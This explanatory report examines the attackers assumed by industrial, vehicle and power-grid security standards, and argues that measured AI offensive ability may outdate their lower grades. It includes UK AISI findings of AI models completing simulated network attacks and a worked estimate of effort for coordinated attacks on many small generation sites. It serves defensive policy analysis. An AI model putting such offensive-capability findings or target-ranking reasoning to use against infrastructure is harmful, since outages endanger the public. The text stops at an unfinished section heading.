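# The attacker assumed in security standards for automated grids, vehicles and logistics

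## What an assumed attacker is and what it decides

In security engineering, the assumed attacker is the attacker a defence should withstand, described by skill, time, knowledge, money and access. A locksmith assumes one when selling a bicycle lock that holds for a few minutes against hand tools. So do the engineers who protect power stations, railways and self-driving trucks against intruders on a computer network. Someone with enough months, enough specialists or a bribed employee will get through any lock or network. The designer therefore has to stop adding protection at some point, and that choice implies an assumed attacker even if nobody writes one down. For example, a water company that leaves the factory password on a pump controller is in effect assuming that nobody hostile will ever find the pump.

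The assumed attacker determines which security measures the owner buys. If the strongest expected attacker is an amateur with a downloaded tool, a new password and a firewall will probably be enough. A criminal group with experience of industrial equipment calls for separate networks, stronger logins for staff who connect from home, and somebody to read the alerts at night. Whoever approves the budget will see anything beyond what the assumed attacker requires as waste. Assuming the strongest attacker everywhere also causes problems, because security measures on industrial equipment can interfere with the work. An operator in an emergency needs the controls at once, and NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), the US standards agency's main handbook on the subject, rules out any security measure that impairs safety.

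Nuclear security describes its assumed attacker most explicitly. *Design-basis threat (DBT)*, a glossary entry from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), defines a design basis threat as "a description of the type, composition, and capabilities of an adversary" that a security system should protect against. Federal regulations have included such descriptions since 1979, and the NRC reviews them regularly. The NRC's *Threat Assessment* explains that the commission follows intelligence on potential adversaries to determine how much physical protection is enough, though most of that analysis is secret.

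A design basis threat also sets the maximum severity of attack that a plant's own guards must be able to repel, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Vulnerabilities*. The commission raised that limit in April 2007, after Congress had told it what to consider, and the new text covered attacks by several teams through several entry points. A mock force tries to break into each plant at least every three years. Nuclear plants thus have a written description of the attacker, a body that revises it and regular tests of their defences against it, while most civilian automation has at most the written description.

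### Machines that act on the physical world

Civilian autonomous infrastructure includes electrical substations and small generators, road vehicles, ships, ports, railways and warehouse robots. This equipment switches, steers, lifts or brakes on a computer's command, often with nobody close enough to step in. Engineers call the computers that monitor and control physical equipment operational technology, or OT, to set them apart from office IT. (Car makers seldom use the term, but the small computers behind a vehicle's brakes and steering do the same job.)

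OT relies mainly on the programmable logic controller, or PLC, a small industrial computer that reads sensors and drives pumps, valves, breakers or motors. It is useful because the owner can reprogram it for each site, but anyone who gains the right to change the program can also change what the machine does.

A fault in an automated system can cause physical damage that restoring a backup cannot undo. A pump that runs dry or a crane that drops its load does its damage before anyone investigates. When thieves copy a customer database, the company still has the original and can reset its passwords, and the harm comes later through fraud, fines and embarrassment. Richard Wyman wrote in a paper on industrial control systems that an attack on them begins in the cyber domain but has its most serious impacts in the physical one. False readings can be as dangerous as false commands. NIST's list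 of possible incidents includes sending operators inaccurate information, either to hide an intruder's changes or to provoke a harmful response.

Repair is also slower. An office computer can restart in the middle of the day, while an OT owner often has to schedule an outage days or weeks ahead and test every software change first. NIST says office components usually last three to five years and OT components 10 to 15 years, sometimes longer. An assumption about attackers that shaped a purchase in 2016 may well still be built into equipment running in 2031.

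### From first access to physical effect

A vulnerability is a weakness that an attacker could use, whether in software, in its settings or in the way people work with it. An exploit is the code or procedure that uses it. A zero-day is a vulnerability for which no repair exists yet, usually because the manufacturer has not heard of it. Attackers need zero-days less in OT than in an office because OT flaws are repaired more slowly. A flaw that has been public for a year may still be unrepaired in a substation.

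Owners compensate with network segmentation, dividing a network into parts and controlling what passes between them. NIST recommends a buffer zone between the office and OT networks so that no traffic runs directly between them. It also recommends separate accounts for each network and putting the most critical communications in the most protected layer. Many older systems relied on having no outside connection at all. Remote maintenance and links to business software have gradually reduced that isolation, and NIST no longer considers it sufficient protection.

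Assante and Lee (2015), in *The Industrial Control System Cyber Kill Chain*, divided an attack on an industrial control system into two stages. Stage 1 resembles ordinary espionage. The intruders study the target, enter a network (often the office one), set up a way to return, and collect information, much of it engineering documents stored on office machines. In Stage 2 they develop an attack for that particular installation, test it on identical or similar equipment, which they may have to buy, and only then use it. Months can pass between the two stages. The second stage is needed because each plant's controls are designed for its own process, so an intruder who can reach a valve still has to learn what closing it does.

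An attacker can skip most of Stage 1 if the owner has connected control equipment directly to the internet, and much of Stage 2 if disruption is enough. Assante and Lee judged it significantly easier to stop a control system from working than to manipulate the process in a planned way. They also warned that an intruder who is only looking around can knock out communications by accident. "Physical effect" therefore covers a wide range, from halting a conveyor, which takes modest knowledge, to destroying a chosen machine, which takes something close to an engineering team. An assumed attacker may be capable of the first but not the second.

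### Three ways for a rule to treat the attacker

An unstaffed substation that supplies a small town might have a circuit breaker, the heavy switch that cuts the current to a power line. A control room forty kilometres away opens and closes it by radio, through a programmable logic controller (PLC). To decide how well an owner should protect a link like this, rule-makers have named a type of attacker, scored the effort an attack needs, or ranked the asset without specifying an attacker.

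IEC 62443, the international series of standards for industrial automation, specifies the attacker to defend against. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) describes its four security levels, SL 1 to SL 4, as matching the required countermeasures to the strength of a potential adversary. The breaker's owner might settle on a criminal group that knows control systems, find the corresponding level and buy equipment that meets it. Managers, engineers and insurers can all debate this choice because they can picture the attackers. But the description does not specify how many people fit it. If software lets an amateur do what used to take the group, the standard's wording is still accurate, but an owner who chose a lower level because skilled groups take no interest in small towns now has too little protection.

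ISO/SAE 21434, the road-vehicle standard, offers a way to score the effort instead. It does not cover breakers, but the same reasoning applies to them. An analyst writes out an attack path (come within radio range, get past the login, send the command to open) and estimates the time, expertise, knowledge, access and equipment it requires. Together these estimates give the attack potential, which determines an attack feasibility rating from very low to high. The more effort a path requires, the lower its feasibility. The analyst does not have to guess who the attacker is, but the estimates can go out of date. If getting past the login took an expert three weeks in 2021 and takes two days now, the old rating is wrong, and anyone with the worksheet can correct it. This is an advantage over a verbal description, provided somebody goes back to the worksheet.

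Under the North American grid rules, the owner would ask what the power system loses if the substation fails or is misused. Losing a small town's supply counts as a small loss, so the site goes into a low impact tier and its owner has light security duties. Regulators and owners both like that the ranking doesn't change as attackers learn new methods. But the people who chose the controls for each tier must have had some attacker in mind, and that assumption is harder to find and revise because it is unstated. Ranking sites one at a time also leaves out an attacker who opens two hundred small breakers on the same evening.

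In practice the approaches mix. Under IEC 62443, owners set their target level after a risk assessment that weighs threat and risk together, and vehicle engineers consider both how feasible an attack is and how much harm it would do. The rules differ in what changes when attackers improve: the choice of level, the score, or nothing.

### When the rules were written and when AI became measurable

The committees finished most of these rules before anyone regularly tested AI models for attack skills. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, began such tests in November 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Its tests include cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. Its report on the hardest range, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, appeared on 1 December 2026.

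| Date | Rule or standard | AI attack ability |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | IEC 62443-3-3, security levels for industrial systems; version 5 of the North American grid rules, with impact tiers | |
| 2017 | International Maritime Organization resolution on cyber risk in ships' safety management | |
| 2021 | ISO/SAE 21434 and UN Regulation No. 155 for road vehicles; CLC/TS 50701 for European railways | |
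| 2022 | Ship classification societies' first common requirements for new ships, UR E26 and E27 | |
| September 2023 | Third revision of the NIST guide to OT security | |
| November 2023 | | AISI begins testing; models of late 2023 complete 9% of apprentice-level cyber tasks, by AISI's count |
| 2025 | | About 50% of the same grade of task; first completion of a task meant for experts with over ten years' experience |
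| April 2026 | | AISI reports the first model to complete a simulated attack on a small company network |
| December 2026 | | Two models solve the institute's hardest range |

The industrial security levels came more than ten years before the first of those tests and more than twelve years before the first completed network attack. The vehicle standard came a little over two years before the first test and about four and a half years before the first completed attack. No comparable measurements of AI models were available when these rules were written.

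Their assumptions may still be right. The top grades in some of these standards already assume well-resourced attackers, and an AI model may add little to what such attackers could do. AI is more likely to undermine the assumptions behind the lower grades, because owners who chose them often relied on attackers being unskilled or few.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) takes a firmer view in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), which holds that progress in frontier models changes the risk calculation for all organisations. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the centre also considers a cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier likely to be out of date. Read literally, that covers nearly every rating that vehicle and plant engineers have produced under the standards in the table.

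### The attacker's inputs

To say which part of an old assumption about the attacker has changed, one has to break the attacker down into separate characteristics. *CPDY* (2016), a paper on formal models of attacks against physical systems, reviewed earlier attacker profiles and found that they all describe the attacker by a set of dimensions, such as distance from the system, knowledge of its physics, tools, financial support and a preference for staying hidden. NIST describes adversaries by capability, intent and targeting; for accidents and equipment failures it records only the range of effects. The vehicle standard's five factors do not include money or motive. Combining these overlapping lists gives seven inputs.

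- Skill is general competence at finding and using vulnerabilities, and it carries over from one target to the next.
- Time means the hours of work an attack takes, and also the days available before the owner notices the intruder or repairs the flaw.
- Knowledge of the target is local: which breaker feeds which line, what the PLC's program does, who answers the alarm. A brilliant intruder can lack it, and a retired technician may have plenty.
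- Equipment includes software tools, radio gear and, for a planned physical effect, a copy of the target's hardware to test on.
- Access ranges from an internet connection through a stolen login to a hand on the cabinet door. It can replace nearly everything else. In the rules that *CPDY* sets out, an attacker with physical access can simply damage a tank or operate it by hand.
- Money buys a good deal of the other inputs, including specialists, hardware, stolen passwords and computing time for an AI model. Because of this the inputs are not independent, and a method that adds them up as if they were may count the same obstacle twice.
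- Motive determines whether anyone spends the rest on a particular site, and how much risk of discovery they accept. The NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) rates AI as unlikely to change the goals of hostile actors fundamentally, but highly likely to increase the speed, scale and efficiency of their work. Even with unchanged goals, a cheaper attack can bring in targets that were previously not worth the cost.

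## Industrial security levels and the attackers they name

Only a few of the IEC 62443 documents describe an attacker. The IEC develops the series with ISA99, a committee of the International Society of Automation (ISA), a professional body for automation engineers. The series began in process industries such as chemicals and oil and later spread to buildings, medical devices and transport, according to *Security of Industrial Automation and Control Systems*, an overview from ISAGCA, an industry alliance that ISA founded. Part 3-2 explains how a plant owner should assess risk and choose a security level. Part 3-3 (IEC, 2013) lists what a whole control system must be able to do at each level, and Part 4-2 (ISA, 2018) does the same for single products such as a controller or a network switch.

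### From a plant drawing to a target level

Suppose a town's waterworks has an office, a control room, a pumping station across the river and a link that the pump manufacturer uses for maintenance. The owner first decides which equipment the assessment will cover, then divides it into zones and conduits. A zone is equipment grouped together because of its risk, and a conduit is a communication route between zones. Here the office, the control room and the pumping station would probably each become a zone, and the maintenance link would be a conduit that deserves a close look. The owner then assesses the risk for every zone and conduit, gives each a target security level (SL-T), and writes down the resulting security requirements. Singapore Standards' *SS IEC 62443-3-2:2026* (2026), a national edition of part 3-2, has the same steps in the same order.

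To assess risk, the owner must estimate both harm and likelihood. Part 3-2 has three categories of harm, which VDMA's *Applied Risk Management for Plant Operators & Asset Owners* (2025), a guide from the German machinery industry association, explains with examples. Category A includes deaths and prolonged outages, B includes injuries that lead to lost working time, and C covers minor, local trouble. VDMA rates the PLC of a typical machine A for operations and B for both money and safety. A zone takes the highest rating of anything inside it, so one important controller can raise the rating of a whole pumping station.

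Likelihood is harder to estimate. VDMA finds that part 3-2 treats it in rather abstract terms, so its guide borrows the vehicle industry's method of scoring attacks. Other companies use a simple grid. In the example in Schneider Electric's *IEC 62443 Standard*, an attack with major impact leads to SL 1 if the owner considers it remote, SL 2 if unlikely, SL 3 if possible and SL 4 if likely. The same pumping station can therefore be assigned any level from SL 1 to SL 4, depending only on the owner's estimate of likelihood.

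A grid like this brings in the attacker twice. How likely an attack is depends partly on who could carry it out, and the level that comes out of the grid has its own description of an attacker. Nobody has to check that the two agree. A site with critical impact and a remote likelihood gets SL 1, which is meant for mistakes and casual misuse. A warehouse whose loss would be minor gets SL 2 even if an attack is certain, however skilled the criminals are. (Some engineers would avoid the problem by letting the consequences alone decide the level.)

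Schneider Electric's risk matrix sets a target of SL 2 when an attack with major impact is unlikely and SL 3 when it is possible. If attackers improve enough to move an attack from unlikely to possible, the target rises only when someone repeats the assessment. VDMA tells owners to repeat it periodically and after any change.

After setting the target, the owner buys products. Each supplier states a capability level (SL-C), the level that a product can support if the installer sets it up properly. Old equipment often cannot reach the target, so the series allows compensating countermeasures, as IEC explains. For example, the waterworks might put a gateway in front of a twenty-year-old pump controller to handle the logins. Finally, the owner compares the finished installation with the target to determine the achieved level (SL-A). This can fall short even if every product is certified, for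 example because an installer left a login function switched off.

### Four attackers and several readings of them

The most recent official wording of the levels is in *EN IEC 62443-4-2:2019/prAA:2026* (2026), a draft amendment to part 4-2 from CENELEC, the European committee for electrotechnical standards. The draft describes the attackers by four criteria.

| Level | Means | Resources | Skills | Motivation |
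|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL 1 | none (casual or coincidental misuse) | none stated | none stated | none stated |
| SL 2 | simple | low | generic | low |
| SL 3 | sophisticated | moderate | specific to control systems | moderate |
| SL 4 | sophisticated | extended | specific to control systems | high |

The steps between the levels are uneven. SL 1 has no attacker in the ordinary sense, since nobody is trying to get in. All four criteria rise between SL 2 and SL 3, but only resources and motivation rise between SL 3 and SL 4, while means and skills stay the same. Because skills and resources rise together from SL 2 to SL 3, no level describes an attacker with expert skills and few resources, a combination that AI may make more common.

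Companies that use the standard have turned these adjectives into descriptions of attackers. Schneider Electric does so in a table, and PLCnext's *Security Levels*, a help page for a line of controllers from the German manufacturer Phoenix Contact, gives a profile for each level. *IEC 62443 Security Levels* (Niedermaier, 2026) is a short version for students, written with the help of AI, so it is a weak authority on the standard but a fair sample of how people teach it.

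| Level | Schneider Electric | PLCnext | Niedermaier |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL 1 | an individual's mistake | careless operators, maintenance staff or internet users | unintentional errors |
| SL 2 | cybercrime, a lone hacker | people with generic skills, often using automated tools against many plants | amateurs with downloaded tools, disgruntled employees |
| SL 3 | hacktivists, terrorists | experts who attack for profit | hacktivists, organised crime |
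| SL 4 | a nation state | government organisations, whatever the cost | nation states |

Schneider Electric's table and the PLCnext page match at the top and bottom of the scale but differ on criminals. The table puts cybercrime at SL 2, while the PLCnext page puts attackers who work for profit at SL 3. A waterworks owner who worries mainly about ransomware (software that locks a victim's computers until the victim pays) could therefore choose either level and cite a manufacturer in support. VDMA's guide describes cybercriminals as highly organised and well funded, with advanced tools, which fits SL 3 better than the "isolated individual" in Schneider Electric's row for SL 2.

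Disgruntled employees are hard to assign to a security level. Niedermaier puts them at SL 2, presumably because they have few resources, but an employee may have a working login and know exactly which valve matters. Of the seven inputs to an attack, the four criteria cover skill, equipment, money and motive. They leave out time and access, and they cover knowledge of the target only as familiarity with control systems in general. PLCnext interprets that criterion as knowledge of the particular plant, which far fewer people have.

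### Seven requirements, seven numbers

The series sorts its security measures into seven foundational requirements. At the waterworks they would mean roughly this:

- Identification and authentication control: the pump controller establishes who or what is connecting to it.
- Use control: an operator who may start a pump still cannot rewrite the pump's program.
- System integrity: nobody can alter the software or the commands without authorisation.
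- Data confidentiality: outsiders cannot read stored files or network traffic.
- Restricted data flow: the office network reaches the pumps only through controlled routes.
- Timely response to events: the system records intrusions and tells someone.
- Resource availability: the pumps keep running when somebody floods the network with traffic.

A zone has a level for each of these, from 0 (no requirements) to 4. Engineers write the seven levels in a fixed order as a vector, and IEC gives (3,3,3,1,2,1,3) as an example. If the pumping station had this vector, its logins, permissions, software integrity and availability would be at level 3. Confidentiality would be at level 1, because an outsider could do little with the water pressure readings. With a single level for the whole zone, the owner would have to either pay for level 3 encryption the station doesn't need or accept level 1 logins on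 the pumps.

The vector also means that one zone can have several assumed attackers, which a single label such as "an SL 3 plant" would hide. In IEC's example, the logins should hold against experts in control systems, but the sixth number, for noticing and responding to events, is 1, so the monitoring only has to cope with accidents. An expert who got past the login might work undisturbed for weeks. An owner could defend that choice at a site where staff are always present, but it looks like a mistake for an unattended pumping station.

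### Two requirements followed through the levels

Under each foundational requirement, the standard sets basic requirements and adds enhancements as the level rises. These turn the descriptions of attackers into requirements for equipment, as two examples from CENELEC's draft for components show. The first concerns people who log in, and the second concerns devices that exchange commands, such as the control-room computer and the pump controller.

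| Level | People | Other devices |
|---|---|---|
| SL 1 | must log in; colleagues may share an account | no check required |
| SL 2 | each person has a unique identity | devices identify themselves and check each other |
| SL 3 | multi-factor login on every interface that people use | each device has a unique identity |
| SL 4 | nothing further | nothing further |

Multi-factor login asks for two different kinds of proof, such as a password and a code from a phone, so a stolen password alone is not enough. Part 3-3, which covers whole systems, introduces it more gradually. O'Reilly's *Additions to the IEC 62433 Standard*, an appendix to a book on industrial security, lists it from SL 3 for connections over untrusted networks, such as the internet, and at SL 4 for all networks. The waterworks could therefore meet SL 2 and still let the pump manufacturer log in from outside with only a password.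 The reasoning may have been that someone with simple means and low motivation would not obtain that password. That is a reasonable guess for one target, but less so if the attacker tries the same stolen passwords on thousands of sites.

The largest increase in device identification requirements comes lower down, between SL 1 and SL 2. A controller that meets only SL 1 need not identify the machine sending it commands. Anyone who reaches its network may be able to operate the pump, so protection depends on keeping strangers off that network. This is suitable if the assumed attacker gets onto the network by accident, because people seldom send a valid pump command by mistake.

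CENELEC's draft adds nothing at SL 4 for either requirement, so a component that meets SL 3 on these points also meets SL 4. For whole systems, SL 4 adds slightly more. Among the first twelve requirements for identification and login in O'Reilly's list, two enhancements begin at SL 4: multi-factor login on all networks, and limits on how long any user, including software users, may keep a password. In this part of the standard, the assumed attacker changes from one with moderate resources to something like a nation state, but the owner only has to add a second login factor inside the plant and a schedule for changing passwords. Other parts may add more.

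CENELEC's draft does make an exception for emergencies: identification and authentication must not prevent local emergency actions, such as stopping a pump by hand.

### What vendors certify and what operators aim for

Manufacturers certify products because regulators, insurers and buyers ask for independent evidence, according to ISASecure's *IEC 62443 Certifications*. ISASecure is a certification program that grew out of ISA, and its public list, *ISA/IEC 62443-4-2 Certified Components*, gives some idea of the levels vendors choose. The list had 97 entries in September 2026. The table divides them at 23 July 2024, when ISA publicly called for level 2 as the minimum.

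| Certified level | Dated before 23 July 2024 | Dated after | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 44 | 22 | 66 |
| Level 2 | 20 | 6 | 26 |
| Level 3 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Level 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 68 | 29 | 97 |

About two thirds of the certified products are at the level meant for casual and accidental misuse. Five are at level 3: two versions of a power controller, a general-purpose controller, a remote terminal for street cabinets and a security platform for railways. None are at level 4. This is still an improvement on some years ago, when *IEC 62443-4-2, the need to secure components*, an article from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, reported that no certified device had gone above level 2.

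ISA's *Commercial Off-the-Shelf Components Need Elevated Cybersecurity Protection* (2024) calls for a higher minimum security level. The ISA Security Compliance Institute's *62443 SL2 as a Minimum Baseline* (2024) argues for this from the definition of SL 1, which covers only coincidental or casual access and misuse. A product built to SL 1 therefore need not withstand a deliberate attacker. The criticism comes from people who work with the standard every day, since the institute represents plant owners, suppliers and certifiers.

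Vendors have not visibly responded to the call. Level 1 accounts for 76% of the certificates dated after it and 65% of the earlier ones, but the later group is small, and two manufacturers, one of chillers and one of energy management devices, supplied 14 of its 22 level 1 entries. The list also includes several versions of the same product and certificates from an older scheme, and it omits products that other bodies certified. It supports the claim that level 1 is common and level 4 is absent, but it is weak evidence of a trend.

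There is advice for operators on which level to target but hardly any data on their choices, since few publish them. Niedermaier recommends SL 2 for most plants, SL 3 for energy, water and chemicals, and SL 4 only for sites important to national security. A waterworks owner who followed that advice would have five entries to choose from on ISASecure's list, one of them for railways. The rest of the protection would have to come from compensating countermeasures or from products that meet SL 3 without this certificate.

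### No budget, no hours, no success rate, no date

The four definitions contain no quantities, so "moderate" resources could mean ten thousand euros or ten million. Schneider Electric's table comes closest to a figure, with a hacker group at SL 3 and multi-disciplinary teams at SL 4, but it does not specify the size of the group or how long it works.

The definitions also do not specify how long a defence should hold. Safes often carry a rating in minutes against stated tools, so a safe fails if a tester opens it sooner. An SL 3 plant cannot fail in this way, because no one has specified how much effort an SL 3 attacker would make before giving up. Evaluators instead check for the listed measures. IEC (2025) published a method for doing so, which aims to have two evaluators reach the same result for the same component. They could still agree that a controller has multi-factor login without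 knowing whether it would delay an expert by a day or a month.

The security levels also don't specify an acceptable success rate for attacks. A plant whose owner accepts one success in a hundred serious attempts is very different from one whose owner accepts one in ten. PLCnext compares security levels with the safety integrity levels that engineers use for equipment such as emergency shutdown systems. Engineers can calculate a safety level from measured failure rates and the estimated probability of human error. PLCnext treats a security level as a qualitative grade and considers it more complex to determine, because the causes of an incident range from carelessness to deliberate attack. Attackers also choose when and where to strike, so the frequency of past attacks is a poor guide to the next year.

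The missing date causes the most trouble over time. "Generic skills" presumably means whatever an ordinary technically minded person can do, and that changes. If the phrase is read as of 2013, SL 2 describes an attacker who is becoming scarce, and a plant that meets it is protected against the attackers of that time. If it is read as of today, the attacker at SL 2 improves every year while the required measures stay the same, so a product could keep its certificate after it no longer matches the definition. PLCnext advises owners to monitor the threat and develop their measures as attack methods change, which is sensible under either reading, but it does not tell them when SL 2 is no longer enough.

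### Revisions in 2025 and 2026

CENELEC's draft amendment comes closest to revising the definitions. It keeps the four attackers, with the same means, resources, skills and motivation, but makes a more modest claim for each level, which now "reduces at minimum the risk" of misuse by its attacker. PLCnext gives the existing formal definition of a security level as a level of confidence that a system is free of vulnerabilities and works as intended. The draft replaces this with a more modest definition, a "set of security measures that supports a degree of risk reduction". It lists the attackers separately, as assumptions on which the levels are based.

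The committee wants the draft of part 4-2 to match the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security requirements for products with digital parts, so that manufacturers can use the standard to show compliance. The draft also adds a full evaluation method with graded sets of security tests. Those tests might eventually connect a level with a measured attack, although the levels are still defined in words. SIST (2026), the Slovenian standards institute, issued the copy of the draft that went out for comment, with a deadline of 5 June 2026.

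*The CRA Timeline* (2026), a chart from the certification company exida, shows second editions of IEC 62443 parts 4-1 and 4-2 in preparation, expected between late 2026 and early 2028. ISA has revised part 2-1, on how owners run a security program, and added a maturity model. In December 2025, IEC (2025) issued guidance on internet-connected industrial equipment and noted that the drafting committee was revising parts of the series for such emerging technologies. Singapore has just adopted the 2020 text of part 3-2 unchanged, according to Singapore Standards' *Draft SS IEC 62443-3-2:2026* (2026).

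As of December 2026, there is no obvious public sign that the IEC or ISA99 has started work on attackers who use AI, though either may well have discussed the subject without announcing it. ISA's (2025) position paper on AI, published in November 2025, is mainly about using AI safely inside plants.

The US National Security Agency studied controllers for national security systems, the government networks that handle military and intelligence work. Its *Operational Technology Assurance Partnership* (2025) sets out component requirements beyond those of part 4-2. There are six new requirements, according to ISA, and in August 2026 ISASecure was developing a separate certificate for highly critical components in response. The agency evidently considered the existing list insufficient for its own equipment, but it added requirements without changing the definitions of the attackers.

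Any change to the European text will take years to reach plants. The catalogue entry for CENELEC's draft, *Security for industrial automation and control systems* (2026), lists publication for August 2027. CENELEC proposes to give countries 36 months after the text becomes available to withdraw conflicting national standards. If this schedule holds, the present version could remain in use somewhere in Europe until August 2030.

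## Power grid tiers and the size of the site

The mandatory security rules for the North American grid rank control systems only by the harm that their loss or misuse would cause. Unlike IEC 62443, they don't describe an attacker. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes these Critical Infrastructure Protection standards (NERC CIP), and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) must approve them in the United States. The three tiers of high, medium and low impact date from version 5, which FERC approved in 2013.

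### How a site gets its tier

The rules apply to the bulk electric system, which is roughly the transmission lines at 100 kilovolts (kV) and above and the larger power stations connected to them. A wind or solar farm usually counts only if its capacity exceeds about 75 megawatts (MW). The latest version of the classification is NERC's *CIP-002-8*, which FERC (2026) approved in March. Its main criteria are these:

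| Tier | What belongs in it |
|---|---|
| High | control centres that coordinate a whole region, balance 3,000 MW or more of generation, or run certain medium-impact plants and lines |
| Medium | power stations of 1,500 MW or more; substations at 500 kV or above; well-connected substations between 200 and 499 kV; automatic systems that can cut off 300 MW of demand; control centres for 1,500 MW or more of generation |
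| Low | other control centres, substations and power stations in the bulk electric system |

Only control centres can be high impact, so even a very large power station is medium at most. For a substation between 200 and 499 kV, the owner counts 700 points for each line below 300 kV and 1,300 for each line above. A total over 3,000 makes the substation medium impact, provided it connects to at least three others. A substation with four 230 kV lines has 2,800 points and is low impact, and a fifth such line would make it medium impact if it meets the connection requirement.

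For power stations, the 1,500 MW test applies to shared control systems that could disturb that much generation within 15 minutes. If a 2,000 MW station has four equal units, each with its own control system, a failure in one system can disturb at most 500 MW, so none of the four is medium impact under this test. Rating separate systems lower makes sense if faults come one at a time, but an intruder whose stolen password works on all four can still shut down the whole station.

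The criteria cover loss, compromise and misuse, but not an attacker's skill, budget or motive. Owners must review their classifications at least every 15 months, but they only have to check their own equipment against the thresholds.

### What each tier must do

Owners of medium- and high-impact systems must keep a list of those systems, put them behind a controlled electronic boundary and check for new software patches every 35 days. Staff generally need multi-factor authentication to log in from outside. A newer standard, CIP-015-1, also requires owners to monitor traffic inside the network. FERC approved it in June 2025 for high-impact systems and for medium-impact systems with outside connections, according to Inside Privacy's *FERC Finalizes New Internal Network Security Monitoring Requirements*.

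Owners of low-impact sites need plans for staff awareness, physical and electronic access, incidents, and the laptops and memory sticks that people plug in, but they do not need a list of their systems. The version in force since April 2026, CIP-003-9, adds controls on remote access by equipment suppliers. Morgan Lewis' *FERC Approves Vendor-Focused Cybersecurity Protections for Low-Impact Systems* (2023) describes these controls as a response to supply chain risk.

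The next version deals with an attack on many small sites at once. NERC's *Low Impact Criteria Review Report* (2022) raised this danger. The resulting proposal for a new standard, NERC's *SAR* (2023), recommended leaving the thresholds unchanged and strengthening the low tier. In 2025, FERC closed its own inquiry into coordinated attacks, partly because NERC had submitted new rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FERC Moves To Bolster Cybersecurity* (2025).

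Those rules are CIP-003-11, which FERC approved in *Order No. 918; Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standard CIP-003-11* (2026). Low-impact sites with outside connections will have to authenticate remote users, protect passwords and other login data in transit, and detect malicious traffic in either direction. CIP-003-9 requires such detection only for suppliers' connections. FERC estimates 154 hours of paperwork for each of 1,673 owners over three years, and one-time costs of about $19,000 for small owners.

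Two members of the public told FERC that this was not enough. Tammer Haddad objected that owners would have to detect intruders but would have no new duty to respond to them. Michael Ravnitzky asked for an "adversary-centric whitepaper" on how an intrusion at a low-impact site could go on to affect the grid. Such a study would have come close to defining an assumed attacker for the tiers. NERC and six trade associations replied that the study would duplicate work already under way, and FERC declined to order it. That work includes a roadmap, published in January 2026, for checking the standards against new risks, including AI. FERC acknowledged that the roadmap does not set fixed timelines for each recommendation.

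### Europe grades the company

The European Union's network code on electricity cybersecurity, Delegated Regulation 2024/1366, has been in force since June 2024. It grades companies on an index of how badly a cyberattack on their operations could disturb electricity flows between countries. A company above the lower threshold is a high-impact entity and must apply minimum controls to the operations concerned. A company above the upper threshold is a critical-impact entity and must apply advanced controls. The lower European grade therefore shares the name "high" with the top North American grade. Grid operators draw up the methods for setting the thresholds, and regulators approve them.

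The attacker matters slightly more here, although the grade still depends on consequences. The code requires repeated risk assessments, from the European level down to individual companies, and these must consider a list of threats that includes attacks through suppliers. That list could include an assumed attacker, and regulators could revise it.

The European code also addresses attacks on many small companies at once. National authorities may add a company below the threshold if one attack could hit a group of companies together and the group's combined score is high enough. Forty companies that each own one wind farm could then count as one large target, but only if an authority recognises the connection between them and chooses to act.

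### How many small farms equal a large plant

Light protection for small sites makes sense if an attacker can disrupt only a few of them at a time. The North American threshold depends on this assumption. In their guidance to version 5, the drafters wrote that they derived 1,500 MW from the largest reserves that grid operators kept against a sudden loss of generation. The grid could already survive losing a smaller plant, so that plant needed less protection. This reasoning holds for one loss, or for several spread well apart in time.

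NERC (2023) proposed a method for including coordinated cyberattacks in transmission planning. Utility Dive quoted NERC as acknowledging that the industry did not generally study such attacks as standard practice.

Two power stations of 1,499 MW would each be low impact, though together they supply nearly twice the threshold. Wind and solar farms are much smaller, so an attacker would need to stop more of them to cause the same loss. The table shows how many would have to stop at once to remove 1,500 MW, and how many to remove 3,000 MW, the sudden loss that the continental European grid keeps reserves to withstand.

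| Size of each farm | 1,500 MW, farms at full output | 1,500 MW, farms at one-third output | 3,000 MW, farms at full output | 3,000 MW, farms at one-third output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 MW | 5 | 15 | 10 | 30 |
| 100 MW | 15 | 45 | 30 | 90 |
| 74 MW (usually outside the rules) | 21 | 61 | 41 | 122 |

Farms seldom all run at full output, but an attacker who is willing to wait can choose a windy night or a sunny noon.

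NERC adds farms together when one control centre runs them. The centre becomes medium impact when the farms total 1,500 MW, which Power Magazine calls the critical threshold for most generation control facilities. An attacker who goes through such a centre therefore faces stronger protection, but one who enters the farms separately, or uses a maintenance login that works at all of them, may face only the low-impact controls.

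Whether fifteen farms are a more attractive target than one large plant depends on how much of the work an attacker has to repeat. A simple estimate is:

total hours = (types of equipment × hours to prepare for each type) + (sites × hours per site)

Suppose attacking a well-protected 1,500 MW plant takes 1,200 hours of expert work, and the attacker could instead target fifteen 100 MW farms running at full output. The hours below are invented to show how the total changes.

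| Case | Preparation | Work at the sites | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| One type of equipment, slow work at each site | 1 × 400 | 15 × 80 | 1,600 |
| Work at each site falls to a tenth | 1 × 400 | 15 × 8 | 520 |
| The same, but with four types of equipment | 4 × 400 | 15 × 8 | 1,720 |
| Four types, and preparation also takes half as long | 4 × 200 | 15 × 8 | 920 |

In the first case the large plant is the easier target, so it is reasonable to guard it more heavily. The two targets take the same amount of work when each farm takes about 53 hours. At 8 hours per farm, the farms together take less than half the work of the large plant. Even on a calm day, when the attacker needs 45 farms, the total is only 760 hours.

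One person working 40 hours a week would need 30 weeks for the site work in the first case and three in the second. The shorter schedule leaves much less time for somebody to notice the first intrusion before the last one is ready.

AI would presumably make the large plant easier to attack too. If every figure in the first case halved, the plant would still take less time to attack, at 600 hours against 800. The ranking of targets changes when the time needed for repeated work falls faster than the time needed to attack a large plant. But an equal fall still matters to an attacker with only 600 hours to spend, who previously could have attacked neither target and can now attack the plant.

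### The attack on Poland in December 2025

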